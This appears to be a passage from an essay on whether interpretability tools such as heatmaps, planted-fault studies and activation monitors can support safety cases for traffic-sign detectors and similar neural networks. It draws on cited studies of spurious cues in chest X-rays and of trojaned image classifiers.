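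The second premise depends on how closely the test images resemble the roads where the detector will be used. Hawkins develops a detector for British roads from images taken in Germany with a different camera. He checks that the cameras are comparable and removes signs that Britain does not use. But Germans drive on the right, so the detector could have learned to expect the roadway on a particular side of the sign. Heatmaps for the German images might mark the sign and its surroundings and look harmless to an engineer. The engineer should repeat the heatmaps and ablations on British images, and test further any unit whose importance changes sharply.

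### Can people find a planted fault?

Researchers can test the third premise by planting a fault in a network and asking people to find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this with dog-breed classifiers in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. The planted faults included shuffled training labels and backgrounds that gave away the breed. The 54 participants saw the networks' predictions along with heatmaps, and failed to identify the defective networks from the heatmaps. They relied mainly on whether the predictions were right. This doesn't work for the faults that matter most here, because a network that relies on a wrong cue can be right on every ordinary test image.

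In that study, the heatmaps did reveal the reliance on backgrounds when the researchers compared them with the known fault. In practice, however, engineers do not know in advance which fault to look for.

A second paper from 2022, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examines this situation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artificial signals in training images, including medical scans, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. They tested heatmaps, scores for named concepts, and rankings of the most influential training images. All three were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially if the signal was not a distinct visible object (a blurred background, for example). Heatmaps also sometimes indicated a planted signal in networks that did not rely on it.

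A clean inspection is weak evidence because inspection can both miss faults and raise false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of networks rely on a hidden wrong cue, and that inspection raises suspicion about 60% of these and 30% of sound networks. Out of 1,000 networks, inspection clears 685, of which 20 have the fault. A clean inspection therefore lowers the chance of a fault from 5% to 2.9%. If inspection does raise a suspicion, the chance that it is right is still under 10%.

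In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 *trojans*, which are triggers that make a network output a chosen class. The triggers were small patches, visual styles or natural objects. The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods, which often failed to mark the triggers even in images that contained them. They then tested seven methods that synthesise images and developed two new variants of the best one. Such methods can in principle reveal a trigger that appears in none of the engineer's photographs.

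Other studies measure whether heatmaps help people predict a network's output. Leavitt and Morcos cite one in which heatmaps did not help with a network that answers questions about images, and another in which they helped only slightly with new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues report the most favourable result in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), a study of 1,150 participants. Heatmaps helped people understand a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, but the benefit varied widely between datasets.

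Together, these studies support the third premise only for cues that occupy a visible region of the image, and mainly when the person already suspects them. An engineer can improve her chances of finding wrong cues by listing plausible ones beforehand, such as poles, kerbs, weather and the edge of the frame, and checking each one, but she may still miss cues that nobody thought of.

### A metal token on chest X-rays

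Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, documented a wrong cue and measured what changed when they removed it from training. They used 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

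A network could therefore do well on pooled data just by recognising the hospital. The usual score is again the AUC, here the share of pairs in which the image with pneumonia ranks above the one without it. About 92% of the pooled pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of these right. The AUC is then about 0.74 + 0.12 = 0.86 without any information about the lungs, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

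A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of the images. Its heatmaps showed strong contributions from the corners of the image, and in individual X-rays they marked a metal token that technicians place on the patient. This shows that an easy cue was available, but does not prove that the pneumonia network used the token.

The pneumonia network trained on pooled data had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. To investigate the cause, Zech and colleagues retrained it on sets of images that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When the rates differed tenfold, its score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

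Removing the link between hospital and disease made the test score a better guide to performance elsewhere. This gives the fourth premise limited support, because a more reliable score does not mean better detection. A manufacturer would also notice that the corrected network scored lower on internal tests than the network with the wrong cue. The decisive evidence came from retraining and from a third hospital's images, while the heatmaps helped to explain where the cue might come from.

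### Watching activations while the car drives

Since nobody can test every scene in advance, engineers also monitor the system in use. EASA's objectives include checking that inputs stay within the conditions for which the maker guarantees performance, and that outputs and confidence stay within set limits. In Hawkins's example, a first step may reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe state. A clear image of something unfamiliar would pass that step but might produce unusual activations.

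*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2019) describes a monitor that stores which units in a late layer are on and which are off for the training images of each class. On the road, the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern differs from every stored one in more than a set number of units. Suppose the only stored pattern for "stop" is 110010 and the monitor tolerates one difference. The pattern 110011 passes, but 001011 differs in four places and raises an alarm, even if the network is 99% confident.

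Other monitors combine the class scores *z* into a single number, for example

$$
E=\ln\sum_i e^{z_i}.
$$

For the 50 km/h sign with scores of 9, 7 and 6 and 451 zeros, *E* is about 9.2. A lamp post that gives all 454 classes a score of 1 has an *E* of about 7.1, so a threshold of 8 would reject it. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, improved this score by first setting most of the activations in a late layer to zero and adjusting the rest. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images were wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. The plain score then detected about 42% of unfamiliar images, and the best version of their method about 77%.

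Those rates are far from sufficient for a car. At 30 frames per second, false alarms on 5% of frames amount to 1.5 per second. If one frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 66 is justified. If frames were independent, waiting for five alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 30 hours. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so their false alarms tend to occur together.

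The unfamiliar images in that test were also mostly easy to tell from ImageNet's classes. On the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the same method's AUC was about 96% for images clearly different from the known classes and about 78% for similar ones. A temporary sign that looks almost like a permanent one belongs to the similar group, which is probably more dangerous on the road.

Activation monitoring mainly addresses the second premise. It can warn that the network is in a state that training did not cover, but it cannot detect a wrong cue that was common in training, such as the metal token in the X-rays, because an image with that cue would produce normal activations.

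### Should a safety case depend on looking inside?

People who consider internal explanation necessary can cite the X-ray example. The test images from NIH and Mount Sinai contained the same wrong cue as the training images, so a model that relied on the cue could still score well. More images of the same kind would only have made the misleading score more precise. Someone has to suspect a cue before anyone can collect images without it, and looking inside the network is one of the few systematic ways to find cues to suspect. It is also hard to show that unintended behaviours are absent, as EASA aims to do, by listing successful tests.

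A fair test of this view would give two teams the same networks with planted faults, the same images and the same number of hours, but give only one team heatmaps, visualisations and ablation tools. Assessors would have good reason to require internal evidence if that team found clearly more of the faults without reporting more false ones. If it found no more faults than the other team, the case for requiring such evidence would be weak.

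Those who rely on testing and redundancy reply that a car needs to stop at stop signs, however its network recognises them. Testing on the images from Indiana exposed the X-ray network's weakness without anyone looking inside it. Tests can also give an assessor a statistical bound on the miss rate, which a heatmap cannot. If a detector finds all of 3,000 independently sampled signs, its true miss rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided that the sample is representative of signs on the road.

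Redundancy could greatly reduce the remaining risk. If the camera and a second channel each independently miss one sign in 1,000, both miss the same sign once in a million. But if one in ten of the camera's misses has a cause that also disables the second channel, both fail about once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Two networks trained on the same images could easily learn the same wrong cue. Zhang and Li, reviewing work up to 2018, found no study focused on defence against such common causes. Measured joint failure rates close to the product of the separate rates would strengthen this position. Accidents caused by faults that an inspection had flagged but independent tests had missed would weaken it.

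On the evidence so far, testing is a better basis for the main argument of a safety case than internal methods, which are most useful for deciding what to test.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues for using interpretable models rather than explaining black boxes or merely testing them. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the model itself, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user cannot tell which. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. For images, her group helped develop ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with prototypes taken from training images and adds up the similarities to get the class score. An engineer can see which comparisons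 decided the result because the network computes its score from them.

However, convolutional layers still calculate the similarities, so a match between a digit 5 and its prototype is as ambiguous as a heatmap that marks the digit. The explanation of the final step is exact, but it does not show what the network uses to calculate the similarities.

The training objective that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added to their driving model is a weaker approach. It scales each map so that its values add up to at most 1, takes the highest value at each position across all maps, and rewards a large total. If two maps are both (0.9, 0.1), the total is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Changing the second map to (0.1, 0.9) raises the total to 1.8. The objective separates the maps, but it does not require a map to correspond to a concept that a person would recognise.

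The strongest support for Rudin's position would come from a direct comparison of interpretable and conventional networks on road scenes. The interpretable network would have to match the conventional one on small, damaged and partly hidden signs, and people would have to find more planted faults in it. If it were less accurate on those signs, a car maker would have to weigh the known misses against the benefit of finding faults more easily. If people found no more faults in it than in the conventional network, its readable last step would not have made it easier to check.
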